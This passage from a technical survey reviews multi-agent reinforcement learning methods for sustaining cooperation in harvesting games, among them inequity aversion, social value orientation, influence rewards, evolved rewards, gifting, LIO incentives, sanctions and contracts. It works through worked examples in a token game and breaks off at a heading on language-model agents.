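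Peysakhovich and Lerer's best evidence for prosocial agents comes from games where cooperation is already an equilibrium. In a stag hunt, two players earn the most by hunting together, but one who hunts alone does badly, and foraging is safe. Both hunting and both foraging are equilibria, and selfish learners often end up foraging because each doubts that the other will hunt. Suppose hunting together gives each player 2, foraging gives 1 and hunting alone loses 2. A selfish player hunts only if it thinks the probability that the other will hunt is above 3/4. The threshold falls to 3/8 for a player that counts both payoffs equally, because it also takes into account its partner's loss from hunting alone.

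Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either player more prosocial enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. In their simulations, one prosocial agent in a pair helped almost as much as two. In groups of five, a single prosocial agent helped a great deal at the centre of a star-shaped network but had little influence when everyone played with everyone. In a game where the lowest effort in the group set the result for all, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

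One of their grid games is also called Harvest. Its two players can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both of them 2 points. Neither loses by letting the other pick a mature plant, so mutual waiting is an equilibrium, and a single prosocial player made the pair more likely to reach it. The apple game differs because whoever picks an apple keeps all of it.

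Peysakhovich and Lerer note that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. In the token game, suppose one player gives weight w to the others' returns while the other seven remain selfish. Once w reaches 1/7, that player does best by putting in nothing. The seven then put in 9 tokens each, for a total of 63 instead of 64, and earn 20.25 each instead of 16, while the prosocial player earns only the outside return. For such games, Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend considering strategies that cooperate only if the others do.

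## Fairness, altruism and influence as intrinsic rewards

Giving full weight to the others' earnings moves the equilibrium of the token game to the group's optimum, but it doesn't determine how the harvest is divided, and selfish players can exploit a lone prosocial one. Other intrinsic rewards compare an agent's earnings with the others', or reward the agent for influencing their actions. In Harvest, the results of the best-known design depend heavily on whether agents can punish one another.

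### Inequity aversion

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the ones with less. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned this model into an intrinsic reward. For N players with payoffs r₁ to r_N, the utility of player i is

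Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other players. The α term penalises earning less than others, and the β term penalises earning more. Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt.

This formula suits a game with a single round. In Harvest, two agents with equal harvests rarely pick their apples on the same step, so a comparison of momentary rewards would show constant inequality. Hughes and colleagues therefore replaced the payoffs in the two penalty terms with a running total for each agent, in which older rewards count for less:

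eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ is a second constant between 0 and 1 that sets how fast old rewards fade. Every agent sees the running totals of all the others. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

To see the effect of these values on a single step, suppose the totals are multiplied by 0.975 each step. One agent has a total of 8, and the other four have 20, 8, 8 and 4. The agent can stand still, pick an apple, or use the fining beam, which takes 1 point from the agent and 50 from its target. The other agents receive zero reward on this step unless they are fined.

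| Action | Extrinsic reward | α term | β term | Reward the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | −14.6 | −0.05 | −14.7 |
| Pick an apple | 1 | −13.4 | −0.09 | −12.5 |
| Fine the leader | −1 | −2.5 | −0.50 | −4.0 |

Picking the apple scores 2.2 points more than standing still, which exceeds the apple's own value because picking it also narrows the gap to the leader. Fining the leader scores 10.7 points more than standing still, whereas a selfish agent would only lose 1 point by doing so. The α term thus makes both harvesting and punishing more attractive to an agent that has fallen behind, with a much larger effect on punishing.

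The small β also has a larger effect than it appears to, because an apple that puts an agent ahead of all the others stays in that agent's running total, fading slowly, and is penalised again on every step. With a fading factor of 0.975, those penalties add up to 0.05 × 40, or 2 points, if nobody catches up.

### Fines in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Harvest and Cleanup. Their version of Harvest replaced the time-out beam with the fining beam. Each apple regrew with a probability of 0.005, 0.02 or 0.05 per step when one, two, or at least three other apples were nearby.

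When all five agents had the β term, the group did slightly better than selfish learners in collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. The α term brought a much larger improvement, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent learned to fine the others when they over-harvested, and they learned to harvest more sustainably. But Hughes and colleagues call the outcome grossly inefficient, because the fines left the group's return far below the number of apples it ate.

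Fined agents stay in play, so this improvement did not come from the enforced absences that restored the harvest in the original game. Exclusion may still have contributed, because an agent that keeps away from a guarded patch leaves the apples there unharvested. Hughes and colleagues suggest that avoiding a policing agent in Harvest may itself be cooperative.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether timing mattered by delaying the intrinsic reward. In Harvest, the α term no longer produced effective policing, because the penalty no longer coincided with the over-harvesting that caused it. In Cleanup, the β term also lost its benefit. Both results support their explanation that inequity aversion works as an early warning. Over-harvesting opens a gap in earnings immediately, while the damage it does appears many steps later and is hard to trace to its cause.

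The pattern was reversed in Cleanup, where the β term substantially raised the collective return, with two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning, and the α term did not help. An agent that is ahead in Cleanup can shrink the gap by cleaning the river, which grows apples for others to eat. In Harvest it can only abstain from picking, and whether that closes the gap depends on the constantly changing positions of apples and rivals. A well-timed fine can discourage picking, but fines do not make cleaning attractive.

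Hughes and colleagues also argue that the order in which agents learn matters. In a simplified model, a selfish agent's penalty for being ahead grows with the share of cooperators, so the β term protects cooperation only once several agents already cooperate. They argue that early learning produces these cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest, where agents first learn to over-harvest and agents with the α term can then punish the over-harvesters.

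The α term can also cause purely destructive behavior. In a small game with two agents in separate rooms, the agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed all the other's uncollected apples but gave it nothing in return. Selfish learners ignored the button, but agents with the α term pressed it.

### The same preferences without punishment

The token game has no fines, so it shows what the two terms do by themselves. Let all eight players put in x tokens. A token then returns 18 − 2x net of what it would earn outside. A player who adds a little more gains 18 − 2.25x per extra token, and moves ahead of each of the other seven by 18 − 2x. It has no reason to add tokens if

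18 − 2.25x ≤ β(18 − 2x).

At the group's optimum of 4.5 tokens, this becomes 7.875 ≤ 9β, so β must be at least 0.875. With β = 0.05, the lowest level the players can sustain is about 7.95, barely below the selfish 8. Since the token game has no running totals, β counts only once, and its values are not directly comparable with those in Harvest.

Above 8 tokens each, a selfish player would gain by cutting back. A player with the α term would also fall behind by 18 − 2x for every token withdrawn. It stays where it is as long as

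2.25x − 18 ≤ α(18 − 2x), or x ≤ 18(1 + α) / (2.25 + 2α).

For α = 5 the limit is 108/12.25, or about 8.8 tokens. At that level, the group's net return is about 26, compared with 128 at the selfish equilibrium. As α grows, the limit approaches 9, where the commons returns nothing beyond the outside option. Without a way to punish, aversion to being behind can only keep players over-harvesting. With one α = 5 player among seven selfish ones, the equilibrium remains 8 tokens each. The large effect of one such agent in Harvest therefore depended on the punishment beam.

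The β term has a different weakness. It can keep use low, but it doesn't bring heavy users down to the lowest equilibrium. With β = 0.875 and α = 0, every common level from 4.5 to 8 tokens is an equilibrium, because the term penalizes a player who gets ahead by adding tokens, and a player who withdraws some loses money. Players who start at 4.5 stay there, but players who come down from heavier use have no reason to go below 8.

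Aversion to earning more than others also leaves players open to exploitation. If one of the eight players is selfish, there is an equilibrium in which it puts in 19.2 tokens and the other seven put in 4.8 each. None of the seven puts in more, because it would then earn more than the other six. The selfish player earns about 92 and the others about 23 each. Hughes and colleagues report the same vulnerability in their learning agents, whose β term worked only when nearly the whole group had it.

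Later tests of inequity aversion in Harvest were less favourable. In a two-agent version with the same fines, Wei and colleagues measured a group reward of 0.43 per step for inequity-averse agents and 0.49 for selfish ones, though with only one random seed for each method. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) used four agents, two of which started near the apples and two farther away. Of the seven methods compared, inequity aversion produced the most equal harvests, with a Gini coefficient of 0.087, but low returns.

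Selfish agents in Harvest already share fairly evenly. Wei and colleagues' two selfish agents had an equality score of 0.99, and the eight selfish token players all earn exactly the same. A preference for equality therefore has little inequality to correct, even when the group is depleting its resource.

### Social value orientation

Social psychologists use the term social value orientation for the way a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express that preference as an angle. If agent i earns rᵢ and the others earn r̄ on average, the observed angle is

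θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ).

An angle of 0° means that agent i gets everything, 45° that it earns the same as the average of the others, and 90° that the others get everything. An agent that earns twice the average of the others observes about 27°. Each agent has a target angle θ* and learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ* − θ|

where w sets the strength of the preference. As in the work of Hughes and colleagues, the rewards that enter the angle are smoothed over time.

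McKee and colleagues tested this in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches. They trained 30 agents for each population and drew five at a time to play an episode. In uniform populations all agents had the same target, and in mixed ones the targets varied around a mean. The table gives averages at the end of training.

| Population | Mean target | Collective return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
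| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 |

Agents with a target of 45° did little better than selfish ones, perhaps because the angle ignores the size of the harvest. Eight players at 4.5 tokens each all observe 45°, as do eight players at 8 tokens each, so restraint and overuse satisfy the target equally well.

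Populations of pure altruists harvested the most, but most of the reward went to a few agents. Although all of the agents preferred that others have the apples, they specialised, with most holding back and a few harvesting against their own target. The mixed population with a mean of 75° had a return about a quarter lower, but distributed it much more equally. In Cleanup, the same mix had both a higher return than the pure altruists (1,939 against 564) and higher equality.

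McKee and colleagues also found that the median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones. This is weaker evidence for diversity than it appears, because the uniform group pooled selfish, equal-minded and fully altruistic populations, while the mixed group covered the angles in between. At a mean of 45°, where the comparison is closest, mixing raised the return in HarvestPatch by about 15 per cent, well within the spread between runs. McKee and colleagues also chose w by testing values only on altruistic populations, which favoured the altruists.

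McKee and colleagues recorded 100 episodes from one mixed population with a mean target of 75°. Agents with higher targets had two habits that directly protect the resource. They more often left the last apple in a patch, and they kept farther from other agents, which spread the harvesting over more patches. On a scale where 1 means never taking a last apple, an agent whose target was 15° higher scored about 0.1 higher.

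### Altruism combined with fairness

Altruism increases the harvest but may leave it with a few agents, and fairness equalises shares without necessarily increasing the total. Several designs combine the two. Wei and colleagues used a function from economics in which one parameter sets the weight on the agent's own return and another the dislike of inequality. For two agents with returns R₁ and R₂, the first agent's utility is

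U₁ = [αR₁^ρ + (1 − α)R₂^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here α measures selfishness and is unrelated to the α in inequity aversion. When ρ = 1, the function is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalise unequal returns more.

In two-agent Harvest, with α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6, this pair earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for agents trained on the average of both rewards and 0.49 for selfish agents. Equality was 0.96. The combined agents kept collecting apples at a steady rate until the end of an episode, by which time selfish agents had almost emptied the map.

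Altruism probably accounts for most of this gain. At these settings, an agent values 50 apples for itself and 150 for its partner at about 116, compared with 100 for an equal split. Separate tests by Wei and colleagues also support this explanation, because lowering α removed the decline in harvests during training, whereas changing ρ from 1 to −1 in a group of five made no significant difference. Even a ρ of −10 only reduced the decline.

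A logarithm offers another way to combine the two aims. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, have each agent maximise

log Vᵢ + α · Σⱼ log Vⱼ

where V is an agent's expected return, the sum runs over the other agents and α is the weight on them. An extra apple adds more to the logarithm of a small return than to that of a large one. At α = 1, the agents maximise the product of all returns, which collapses if anyone gets almost nothing.

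In the token game, this objective determines how the tokens are divided, which a plain sum leaves open. At α = 1, the product of the returns has a single maximum, at 4.5 tokens for each player. The logarithm does not change how much altruism is needed for restraint, however. If all eight players use the same α, an equal equilibrium requires x = 72 / (9 + 7α), the same formula as for a weight on the others' ordinary returns.

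Xu and colleagues tested the method only in Cleanup, with seven agents and short episodes of 100 steps. At α = 1, agents collected about 120 apples per episode when they learned from the sum of logarithms and about 40 when they learned from the plain sum. Under the plain sum, two agents did all the picking. In a separate comparison of weights, α = 0.7 gave the best harvest and α = 1 the worst. Neither result shows how well the method would work when the task is to leave apples unpicked.

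### Adjusting conflicting gradients

Kim and Sycara tested their method in Harvest. They left the rewards unchanged and changed how the agents learn from them. Each agent computes one gradient for its own return and one for the group's average return. A gradient is the direction in which small changes to the agent's policy raise a return fastest. If a step along one gradient would not lower the other return, the agent follows a weighted mixture of the two. If the gradients conflict, it follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would lower the other return.

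For example, take g = (2, 1) and G = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1, and a negative inner product means a conflict. An agent that earns less than the group's average starts from its own gradient and removes the harmful part:

g − [(g·G)/(G·G)] · G = (2, 1) + 0.5 · (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

This direction still raises the agent's own return and, for a small step, leaves the group's unchanged. An agent that earns more than the average would correct G in the same way and follow (−0.6, 1.2), which raises the group's return without lowering its own.

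In Harvest, agents trained on the group's return learned to preserve the orchard, but the two that started near the apples took more of the harvest. With the gradient rule, all four earned similar amounts, and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.182 to 0.093. Both the average return and the poorest agent's return were higher than under any of the six alternatives. These figures are averages over four runs. The method still relied heavily on the group's return, which Kim and Sycara weighted at 0.8 whenever the gradients agreed.

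Kim and Sycara prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently small step lowers neither a player's own return nor the group's. In a shared harvest, this guarantee can leave players at the selfish equilibrium. Suppose token players use the rule and start at 12 tokens each. Cutting back raises both returns, so they come down to 8. Below 8, cutting back further would raise the group's return but lower the player's own. Each player has only one number to adjust, so removing the conflicting part of the step leaves nothing, and the players stop at 8, the selfish equilibrium. To get from 8 to 4.5, each would have to accept a step that lowers its own return when the others' use stays fixed. A neural network has many parameters and may find changes that raise both returns, such as walking to a fuller patch. This may explain why the method did well in Harvest despite the limit.

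### Influence over other agents

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a reward that makes no reference to anyone's earnings. It pays an agent for actions that change what others do. After choosing an action, agent k asks how each other agent j would probably have acted if k had done something else. Its intrinsic reward is

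cₖ = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) ]

where p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) is the probability of each action by j given what k did in situation s, and p(aⱼ | s) is the average of those probabilities over everything k might have done. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is zero when k's choice makes no difference.

Suppose a neighbour leaves a patch with probability 0.9 if the agent approaches and 0.1 if it stays away, and the agent does each half the time. On average, the neighbour leaves with probability 0.5. Approaching then has an influence of

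0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

To calculate the influence reward, an agent must predict how others will respond to its actions. In one of their experiments, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent its own learned model of the other agents, which it used to simulate their responses to alternative actions. They report that agents with the influence reward earned higher collective rewards than strong baselines in Harvest- and Cleanup-type games, where the baselines often failed to learn.

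The formula does not favour conservation, however. The influence would also be 0.37 if the agent's approach caused the neighbour to strip the patch with probability 0.9 instead of leaving it. In the token game, adding two tokens lowers another player's best choice by one, and withdrawing two raises it by one. Both count as influence, though adding tokens crowds the other player out. The reward can help agents coordinate by making their actions informative to one another, but whether they coordinate on restraint depends on their other incentives. An influence reward is therefore a weaker reason to expect sustainable harvesting than a term that counts the losses of others.

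### Evolved rewards and the charge of assuming cooperation

All these designs are open to the objection that building in concern for others assumes the cooperation the experiment was meant to explain. Hughes and colleagues raise this objection against training agents on the group's total return, which they say assumes away the problem of how altruism emerges in individuals. A milder version applies to their own agents, because they built in the concern for equality and searched for the values of α and β that worked best.

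Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried to answer the objection by letting selection find the intrinsic reward. Each agent's intrinsic reward came from a very small neural network:

uᵢ = v₁ · max(0, w₁·fᵢ + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·fᵢ + b₂)

The list fᵢ holds the running totals of recent rewards for all five players, with the agent's own total first. The weights v and w and the constants b start with no preference for fairness or altruism. Each agent learns a policy within its lifetime from the sum of its extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. Over a longer period, the more successful agents in a population of 50 pass on their settings with small random changes.

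Results in Harvest depended on how Wang and colleagues organised the selection:

- Without a reward network, groups ended at about 400 points per episode, roughly what they get by picking as fast as they can.
- When each agent had its own network, met others at random and was selected for its own return, groups did only moderately better. In Cleanup this arrangement brought no improvement at all.
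- When Wang and colleagues also grouped agents with others of similar cooperativeness, returns were very high. Grouping without reward networks had no effect.
- When all five players in an episode shared one network, and selection among networks went by the group's total return, random groups did about as well as the sorted ones and as the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues.

The token game shows why sorting helps. A lone restrained player earns only about half as much as its selfish rivals, so selection by individual earnings removes restraint. If restrained players meet only each other, they earn 40.5 each, while selfish players who meet only each other earn 16, so the same selection rule favours restraint.

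The evolved networks also differed between games. In Cleanup, one of the two units evolved to have almost no effect, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, v₁ and v₂ were both large and had opposite signs. Since the weights w were mostly positive, they can produce a bonus that rises with the group's recent harvest up to a point and then falls. That would fit their suggestion that Harvest needs a reward that also discourages over-exploitation. The shared networks based on past rewards discouraged over-exploitation with less fining than individual networks did, so costly punishment is not the only way to restrain harvesting in this game.

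These experiments answer part of the objection, because selection found preferences that suited each game without anyone telling the agents what to value. But Wang and colleagues chose selection rules that favored cooperation, so the assumption of cooperation moved from the agents' rewards to those rules. For the sorted groups in Harvest, they ranked agents by how far their earnings fell below the group's average, a measure that cannot distinguish restraint from incompetence. For the shared networks, they used the group's total return to measure success. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, read the results similarly, noting that altruistic motivations did not evolve when fitness depended on individual rewards alone.

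How serious this objection is depends on what the designs are for. A built-in preference does not fully explain how cooperation arises among self-interested individuals, and the evolved version also requires an explanation of why groups sort themselves or share a norm. The objection does not matter to an engineer who controls every harvester and can install the preference directly. If each harvester belongs to a different owner who keeps the versions that earn the most, the closest experiment is the one with individual networks and random groups, in which selection produced only a modest improvement.

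## Gifts and penalties between harvesters

Harvesters with different owners cannot program one another's preferences, but they can change one another's extrinsic reward by giving reward to a neighbour that limits its harvest or penalising one that does not. Either action reduces the acting agent's own reward, while everyone who shares the resource benefits. Self-interested learners therefore tend to stop giving rewards and penalties unless something makes up for that loss.

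### Gifts in Harvest

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) gave each of ten agents in Harvest a gifting beam in addition to the time-out beam. The gifting beam had the same range as the time-out beam and delivered 1 point, split equally among all the agents it reached. The agents used deep Q-learning, could not tell one another apart, and had to learn when a gift was worth making. Lupu and Precup compared three budget rules.

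| Rule | Cost to the giver | Effect on the group's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 point per gift | None |
| Fixed budget | Nothing; each agent has 40 points per episode that it can only give away | Adds up to 400 points per episode |
| Replenishable budget | Nothing; the budget starts at zero and grows by 1 for every two apples picked | Adds up to half a point per apple |

Only the zero-sum rule prevented the collapse. Groups without gifts and groups with either gift budget slumped between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, and recovered by keeping one another in time-out. Zero-sum groups dipped slightly and reached their final level around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the rest. These curves are averages over only four settings of the learning method.

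Early skill with the time-out beam explains this result better than generosity does. Early in training the agents act mostly at random, so an agent with others in front of it keeps losing points through unintended gifts. It can avoid those losses by tagging the others first. Zero-sum agents therefore learned to aim the beam early, and could already use it well when over-harvesting began. During the slump, they fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, yet more of their group was in time-out. By the end of training, all the groups had the same number of agents in play.

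Lupu and Precup tested the trained agents for restraint with both beams disabled. Every group eventually became greedy and stripped the orchard. Zero-sum agents took longer to do so, and between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 they still left some isolated apples unpicked. Lupu and Precup believe gifts encouraged this restraint. These agents may also have been slower to become greedy because they had trained in a less crowded orchard.

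### Why a selfish harvester stops giving

Gifting faded out under all three rules. Lupu and Precup explain that an agent does best by accepting the others' gifts and spending its own time collecting apples. They cite two conditions from biology for lasting mutual generosity: many opportunities to return a favour, and a way to recognise cheaters. Harvest offers plenty of opportunities, but agents cannot single out a cheater because they all look alike.

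In a single round of the token game, a gift made after everyone has chosen only costs the giver money. An offer made beforehand can leave the giver slightly better off. Suppose one player commits to paying another 0.25 cents for each token by which the recipient's contribution falls short of 8, and all eight players then settle into their best replies. The recipient cuts back to 7.1 tokens, the other seven go up to 8.1 each, and the total falls only from 64 to 63.9. The giver and the six bystanders each earn 0.45 cents more from the commons, but the giver pays out 0.22 cents. The recipient ends up with 14.6 cents, including the payment, instead of 16.

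That rate is close to the best the giver can choose. At 1 cent per token, the giver would lose 1.7 cents overall. Even at the best rate, each player would rather be a bystander than the giver.

### Learning what to pay

Delay is another obstacle. An ordinary learner evaluates an action by the rewards that follow within the same episode. A gift reduces the giver's reward immediately, but the recipient may need many episodes of learning before it behaves differently, so the giver never learns that the gift led to the benefit.

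Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed a method called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others) to make that connection. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes in what the agent sees and what the others have just done, and sets a payment for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each agent j receives its reward from the environment plus the payments from the others.
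2. Each agent j updates its policy parameters from θⱼ to θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + β·fⱼ, where fⱼ is the direction that raises its total reward and β is the step size. Since the total includes the payments, θ̂ⱼ depends on ηᵢ, the parameters of agent i's incentive function.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Agent i adjusts ηᵢ to raise its own return from the environment in the new episode, minus α times the amount it paid out in the first one.

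If Jᵢ is agent i's return in the new episode, the chain rule gives the direction for the fourth step, apart from the cost:

dJᵢ/dηᵢ = Σⱼ (dθ̂ⱼ/dηᵢ) · (dJᵢ/dθ̂ⱼ)

The first factor measures how the payments changed what agent j learned, and the second measures how agent j's new behaviour affects agent i. LIO is therefore a learning-aware method that shapes other agents through payments, whereas LOLA shapes them through the shaper's own actions.

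In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3, so each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. If agent 1 gives agent 2 a reward of c for cooperating and d for defecting, each update changes agent 2's probability of cooperating by an amount proportional to c − d − 1. Agent 2's cooperation is always worth 2 to agent 1, so agent 1 keeps raising c and lowering d. Once c − d exceeds 1, agent 2 learns to cooperate.

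Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge on mutual cooperation in this game. The proof leaves out the cost of paying, though an agent would still come out ahead by paying slightly more than 1 to gain 2. When they paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner cooperated for the payments and the LIO agent defected. An incentive function serves its owner's interests, so it benefits the group only if those interests match the group's.

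### LIO in Cleanup

Yang and colleagues tested pairs of LIO agents in Cleanup on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares, with episodes of 50 steps and five training runs. Each apple was worth 1 point, and an agent could give the other up to 2 points per step. On both maps, LIO pairs collected significantly more than ordinary learners and inequity-averse agents, and almost as much as a central controller trained on the joint reward. One agent cleaned the river while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

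The payments were fairly well targeted. Yang and colleagues periodically tested the paying agent with scripted partners. At 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, it paid significantly more to a partner that removed waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes it paid for misses too, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and it had forgotten how to tell hits from misses.

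LIO's success in Cleanup does not show that it can restrain harvesting, because Cleanup is a public-goods game. In the two-agent version, an agent rewards its only partner for a visible act. In a shared orchard, it would have to reward nearly every rival for leaving apples on the tree.

The payments also counted very little against the giver. In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues set α to 0.0001, so a payment of 2 points counted as a loss of 0.0002 for the giver, while the recipient learned from the full 2 points. They found that when α was too high, payments fell to zero before either agent could learn what effect they had. A token player that discounted its payments this way would offer 2 cents for each token below 8. It would pay out 14.2 cents to raise its own return from 16 to 19.75 cents. Gifts discounted this heavily are closer to Lupu and Precup's budgets than to their zero-sum rule.

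LIO has also worked when the giver loses the full amount it gives (α = 1), in a game where the gain is much larger than the gift. In the Escape Room, one agent gives up 1 point to pull a lever so that another can collect 10 at the door. Across 20 runs, LIO pairs came close to the best joint score of 9, while agents with an ordinary "give reward" action succeeded only sometimes.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) uses incentive payments instead of fines in Harvest itself, but in a version where success requires much less restraint. An empty square with one apple nearby has a 0.05 chance of regrowing its apple at each step, five times the original rate. In the plus-shaped patch of five apples, harvesters who spare only the last apple therefore get 83 per cent of the best possible yield, compared with 40 per cent under the original rules.

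### Who pays to punish

A penalty has the same difficulty as a gift. In the token game, a player who switches from the group's optimum to its own best reply gains 62 cents and costs the others 17.7 cents each, or 124 in total. If a fine that prevents this costs the punisher 20 cents, the group is far better off when somebody imposes it, but the punisher spends 20 cents to save 17.7. If the fine cost only 5 cents, a player would gain by imposing it, but would still prefer that someone else did. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and economists call the temptation to leave it to others the second-order free-rider problem.

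The time-out beam partly avoids this problem by removing a rival. Inequity-averse agents gave up some of their own reward to fine others because their intrinsic reward made it worthwhile.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, designed an environment that rewarded agents for punishing those who broke a taboo. Eight agents at a time foraged among 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. Each berry was worth 4 points, but an agent that ate a poisonous one earned only 1 point per berry starting 100 steps later. Under a taboo, eating a forbidden berry marked the agent in a colour that only the other agents could see. Hitting any agent with the punishing beam took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35 points, equal to the target's loss, for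 a net gain of 15.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the harm came too long after they ate it. With a taboo on that berry, they first learned to punish marked agents and then to avoid the berry. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made them eat fewer forbidden berries in total. The agents broke the taboos more often early on, which gave them more practice at punishing and more experience of being punished.

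The extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, but it had a more lasting benefit for the accuracy of punishment. Some groups with a single taboo went back to hitting unmarked agents, which loses the group 55 points each time, while groups with two taboos did not.

This shows that a fine that goes to the punisher can sustain enforcement if something reliably identifies the offender. Köster and colleagues supplied both the rules and the marks. The berries also grew back so quickly that the agents hardly competed for them, and the experiment therefore does not show whether such enforcement would stop depletion.

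### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents develop the rules themselves. Every agent can see a record of each chance one agent had to zap another, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it fired. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. It then receives an intrinsic reward for zapping when the classifier puts the probability of punishment at 0.5 or more, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when the probability is lower. The intrinsic reward makes up for what an agent loses by punishing, and no agent needs to see another's earnings.

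Small chance patterns in early learning become norms this way. If agents happen to zap idlers slightly more often, the classifiers learn the pattern, and the intrinsic reward strengthens it.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games that require both effort and coordination. In Allelopathic Harvest, berries come in three colours, and each colour grows faster as its share of the field increases, so a group does best by replanting everything in one colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning the same kind.

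In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more reward, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. They zapped at least as often as other groups, so the gain came from better-aimed punishment. In some runs of Allelopathic Harvest, however, the group settled on blue, a colour that no agent prefers, so the method can also stabilise a bad norm.

In one further test, each agent learned only from the sanctions it saw itself, and groups did better than ordinary learners but worse than with the public record. In another, the classifiers kept learning throughout training instead of stopping early, and returns rose quickly and then fell. Once a behaviour disappears, the classifier gets no more examples of it and may stop predicting that the group disapproves.

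Despite its name, Allelopathic Harvest is mainly about planting, so neither game tests restraint. In both, an agent's colour also showed what work it had last done, or that it had been eating instead. In the apple game, nothing marks an over-harvester, and an agent that arrives at a bare patch cannot tell who took the last apple.

### Contracts and shared stakes

If harvesters agree on penalties in advance and the environment collects them automatically, nobody has to volunteer as the punisher. *Get It in Writing* (2022) studies contracts of this kind, which move reward between agents depending on the state and their actions without changing the total. In its simplest example, an agent that defects owes the other 1.5 units, which is enough to deter defection in the prisoner's dilemma above, where defecting gains only 1. Contracts could instead commit agents to particular actions, but no selfish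 agent would agree to clean the river without getting reward in return, and the designer would have to program the cleaning.

A contract for the token game could charge each player 7.875 cents per token and divide the money equally among the other seven players. Each player then does best by putting in 4.5 tokens, the group's optimum. Each pays 35.4 cents, receives the same amount back, and earns 40.5 cents instead of 16.

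The remaining difficulty is getting everybody to sign. If seven players sign a contract that maximises their joint return and the eighth stays out, the outsider puts in 24 tokens and earns 144 cents, while each signer earns 20.6 cents, so every player would rather be the outsider. A clause that cancels the contract unless all eight sign removes this incentive, because a player who refuses then goes back to earning 16 cents.

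*Get It in Writing* reports some of the strongest results for transfers in a harvesting game. In Harvest and Cleanup, agents that could sign contracts and were trained with a special procedure performed nearly as well as, or better than, a single controller of all agents after a fixed amount of training. Agents with contracts cannot outperform a perfect controller, so where they did better, the controller had presumably not finished learning. The result assumes that someone can observe the actions named in the contract and enforce the payments.

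Reward transfers for individual actions also become unwieldy as games grow. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that a full strategy would have to specify a transfer for every combination of actions in every state. It is simpler to give agents a share of one another's future rewards. In one such method, agents learn during training how much of one another's losses to share.

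Such stakes change incentives in the same way as a built-in weight on the others' earnings. In the token game, players who keep half of their net return and divide the rest equally among the other seven still put in 7.2 tokens each. They reduce this to 4.5 only if each keeps an eighth, which gives all eight players an equal share of every player's net return.

### Laws written by language-model agents

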